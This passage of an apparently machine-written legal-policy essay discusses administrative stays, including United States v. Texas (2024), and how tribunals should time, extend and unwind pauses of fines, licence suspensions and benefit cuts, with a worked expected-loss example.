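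In *United States v. Texas* (2024), an administrative stay lifted a pause instead of imposing one. A Texas law allowed the state to arrest people who had crossed the border illegally and order them to leave for Mexico. A district judge blocked the law, and the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, suspended the judge's order with a one-sentence stay. It delayed the stay's effect by seven days so that the challengers could go to the Supreme Court.

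Justice Alito then kept the law on hold with another administrative stay, issued on 4 March and due to end on 13 March. The Supreme Court's order in *United States v. Texas* (2024) extended the stay until 5 p.m. on 18 March. That day, according to The Volokh Conspiracy, a legal blog, Alito extended it again "pending further order", with no end date.

On 19 March the Supreme Court declined to intervene, which let the law take effect. Barrett (2024), in *United States v. Texas*, wrote that an administrative stay should last no longer than a court needs to decide intelligently whether to grant a longer stay. She worried that judges would put off applying the *Nken* factors for too long. Although the Fifth Circuit had already had all the written arguments for nearly two weeks, she thought it too early to step in and saw no need for a uniform test. Justice Sotomayor's dissent listed five administrative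 stays from the same appeals court that had lasted 41 to 85 days.

Barrett's warning had an immediate effect. Vladeck recounts in *Bonus 72* that the Fifth Circuit hastily scheduled a hearing and withdrew its administrative stay the same night, so the Texas law was blocked again. But her tolerance of flexible stays also had a drawback. Vladeck describes in *Bonus 105* how a Texas district judge later quoted her to justify an administrative stay while a request for an injunction was pending. A restraining order would have had to meet stricter conditions.

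Bayefsky proposes a presumptive limit on administrative stays, such as five business days, with a fast timetable for written arguments set in the same order. Unless the appeal was frivolous, judges would ignore its merits and compare only the harms that could occur during the stay. In a 2018 asylum case, a federal appeals court refused an administrative stay, required all written arguments within three days and ruled on the longer stay six days after the refusal.

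Her approach would suit benefit tribunals. Five working days without money would do the family in the earlier example little irreversible harm in the first week, but by the eighth they could lose their home in that time. A tribunal that cannot rule before the eviction date should grant a bridging pause at once, even if it has not read the file. A strict limit could lead a busy tribunal to renew such pauses routinely, so each renewal should come with written reasons and a date for the decision.

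### Choosing the review date

Whoever decides on the pause can choose a review date by listing the next irreversible event on each side. For the challenger, this may be an eviction, a surgery appointment or the day an employer stops holding a job open. For the authority, it may be the loss of a legal right to collect or the debtor's move abroad. The review should come before the earlier of the two, early enough for the new instruction to reach every program. Some harms, such as a crash caused by a dangerous driver, have no predictable date. In such cases, the authority should be able to request an earlier review if new evidence of danger appears.

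Each extension should require stronger evidence than the last. On the first day, an honest person may have only a plausible account to offer. Three weeks later, she has had time to find a supporting document, so failing to produce one is some evidence against her case. Likewise, if the authority still hasn't produced the camera's calibration record after three weeks, the decider should be more willing to extend the pause.

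When a pause does a lot of harm, it is often best to bring the final decision forward. Under Rule 65(a)(2), an American judge can advance the trial and combine it with the hearing on the interim injunction. In the TikTok case, the Irish court granted the pause on condition that the company try to get an early appeal hearing. But unless a tribunal has spare capacity, hearing one case sooner delays another, so it should give priority to cases where waiting does the most irreversible harm, whether or not enforcement is paused.

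### Ten days to the suspension, sixty to the hearing

Suppose a delivery driver learns that she will lose her licence in ten days because cameras repeatedly recorded her private car speeding. An official has checked the photographs, but they show only the number plate. She says she had already sold the car. The tribunal can hear her case on day 60. Because the suspension is for dangerous driving, she has to request a pause.

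If the suspension is wrong, it costs her 80 a day in lost earnings, plus 4,000 if it lasts 14 days, because her employer will then replace her. If the suspension is right, pausing it exposes other road users to extra crash risk valued at 20 a day. The tribunal initially estimates a one-in-four chance that the suspension is wrong.

Without a pause, a wrong suspension would keep the driver off the road for 50 days and cost them 8,000, whereas pausing a correct one for the same period would do harm worth 1,000. The tribunal should therefore grant a pause, but it need not grant all 50 days at once. It could pause the suspension until day 24 and ask for proof of the sale by then. Assume that 80 per cent of truthful drivers can provide this proof in time, and that 5 per cent of the others produce a convincing forgery.

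| Plan | Loss if the suspension is wrong | Loss if it is right | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| No pause | 8,000 | 0 | 2,000 |
| Pause until the hearing on day 60 | 0 | 1,000 | 750 |
| Pause until day 24, then extend only with proof | 1,376 | 316 | 581 |
| Pause until a hearing on day 30 | 0 | 400 | 300 |

If the driver provides the proof, the chance that the suspension is wrong rises from 25 to 84 per cent, and the pause should continue. If she doesn't, the chance falls to about 7 per cent. Pausing for the remaining 36 days is justified only if the chance is above about 9 per cent, so the tribunal should let the suspension begin. An honest driver whose papers are late would lose earnings from day 24 but would not lose her job, the largest loss, until day 38, so she would have another two weeks to find the proof.

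Moving the hearing to day 30 helps more than the review on day 24, and even the best review date cannot fully make up for a slow tribunal.

The tribunal should decide on the pause by day 8, which leaves two days to update the licence register. If it can't, a bridging pause for the first seven days of the suspension is narrowly justified, because its expected loss is 105, compared with 140 for letting the suspension begin.

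The order should also say what happens if day 24 passes without a review. If the driver has sent nothing, the pause should end. If she has sent her proof and nobody has read it, the pause should continue until somebody does.

### If the challenge succeeds

The authority should first reverse whatever is still doing harm. If a motorist has lost both money and a licence, it should restore the licence the same day and then arrange the refund. The refund should include late charges, collection costs and interest at the rate the authority charges its own debtors. The authority should pay it without requiring a separate claim, since people who have just been through an appeal may not start another procedure for a small sum.

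A restored licence or benefit should count as never having stopped. Otherwise the gap can lead to further losses, such as a higher insurance premium or the loss of an entitlement that depends on continuous payments. The authority should also look for later penalties that rested on the mistake, such as a fine for driving on a licence that it should never have suspended, and reconsider them.

Records held elsewhere often take longest to correct. American lorry drivers and their employers can dispute entries in official safety records through a programme called DataQs. The Trucker's *FMCSA* reports that all states have now adopted new deadlines for these disputes of 21 days for a first review, 21 for a reconsideration and 45 for a final review. A case that goes through all three stages can take 87 days, not counting any time the driver takes between them. The officer who recorded the violation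 may no longer be solely responsible for refusing a correction. There are no national figures yet on whether reviews have become faster.

A driver can lose work throughout those 87 days because of a wrong entry. An authority should mark the entry as disputed from the day of the challenge, so that anyone who checks the record knows not to rely on it. If the challenge succeeds, the authority should send the correction to everyone who received the original entry, with the same confirmation as for a hold.

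### If the challenge fails

A person who loses a challenge has to pay the original amount, but should not have to pay extra because enforcement was paused. Suppose a fine of 100 rises by 50 if the motorist pays late, and the late charge applies during the pause. For someone with a one-in-four chance of winning, the expected cost of a challenge is 112.50, compared with 100 for paying immediately. Paying immediately is cheaper on average for anyone with less than a one-in-three chance of winning, including many people whose fines are wrong.

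Ordinary interest, by contrast, only removes the gain from delay. At 10 per cent a year, it adds about 8 to the fine over 40 weeks. The motorist with a one-in-four chance of winning then faces an expected cost of about 81 and can afford to go ahead, while someone with a hopeless case gains nothing by waiting.

But interest should stop when the authority exceeds its own time limit. Interest on a disputed debt of 1,200 comes to 28 after 12 weeks and 92 after 40. If the authority promised a ruling within 12 weeks but took 40, it should bear the other 64.

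People need a new payment deadline after the ruling. A motorist who challenged a fine on the sixth day of a seven-day deadline would otherwise have one day left to find the money. Two weeks from the day she receives the ruling would be reasonable, and the notice should state the full amount owed, including any interest.

Repaying a benefit is harder. After an eight-week pause, the family in the example owes 800 and has no benefit the agency could deduct it from. If the agency demands it all at once, the family may lose the home that the pause was meant to protect. At 10 a week, repayment would take 80 weeks. The agency should offer a plan like this without being asked and waive interest for people who were living on the benefit.

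### Bonds and promises to pay

English courts usually rely on the applicant's promise to pay damages. In American courts, Rule 65(c) requires an applicant for a restraining order or preliminary injunction to give security, in an amount the court considers proper, to cover the costs and damages of any party who turns out to have been wrongly restrained.

Governments often escape these duties. Rule 65(c) exempts the United States, its officers and its agencies. In 1974 the House of Lords reached a similar result when the British government sought an injunction to enforce a drug price order against the manufacturer Hoffmann-La Roche. The judges held that the government did not have to promise to pay damages, because it was enforcing the law.

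One reason for the exemption is that an agency might enforce the law too timidly if it risked a large bill every time it went to court. But the exemption leaves a citizen in a weaker position than a company in a private dispute, because she may have to offer security to stop the agency, while the agency offers none when it obtains an order against her.

The usual way to correct this imbalance is to let judges excuse the applicant from giving security. In South Carolina, for example, judges can choose whether to require security in Family Court cases, according to a note to *S.C. R. Civ. P. 65*. Enforcement agencies should go further and never ask for security from someone disputing the loss of a subsistence benefit or a fine small enough to collect later.

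Requiring security makes more sense for a large company that disputes a penalty of several million and might become insolvent before the ruling. A bank guarantee lets the company keep trading and assures the authority that it will be paid if the penalty is upheld. But it doesn't reduce any danger the pause creates.

### Restarting in stages

When a wide pause ends, the authority may have tens of thousands of cases waiting. Releasing them all in one week will overwhelm the phone lines and the appeals office, and the people affected will wait longest when mistakes are most likely.

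When a pause ends, the authority should release the held cases only as fast as the appeals office can handle the resulting challenges. If 5 per cent of people challenge, and the office can handle 100 more challenges a week than it already receives, the authority can release 2,000 cases a week. A backlog of 40,000 would then take 20 weeks to clear. If that is too slow, the authority can hire more reviewers or cancel the oldest and smallest fines.

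When the pause ends, the agency should release the cases in stages rather than simply in order of age. Cases with strong evidence that the driver is dangerous should come first, after an official has checked the files. New cases can follow, because the evidence is fresh and people still remember what happened. Old debts should come last, with a new notice and a full period to pay or object, since some people will have moved and others will believe that the court cancelled the debt. Before each increase in volume, someone should check a random sample from the previous stage.

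If FMCSA ends its pause and gives every overdue company the same deadline, they will all try to use Motus in the same few weeks, and the system may fail again. The agency could instead spread the new deadlines over several months according to the last digit of each company's registration number. It could begin with one digit and wait until those companies have managed to file before it sets a date for the next.
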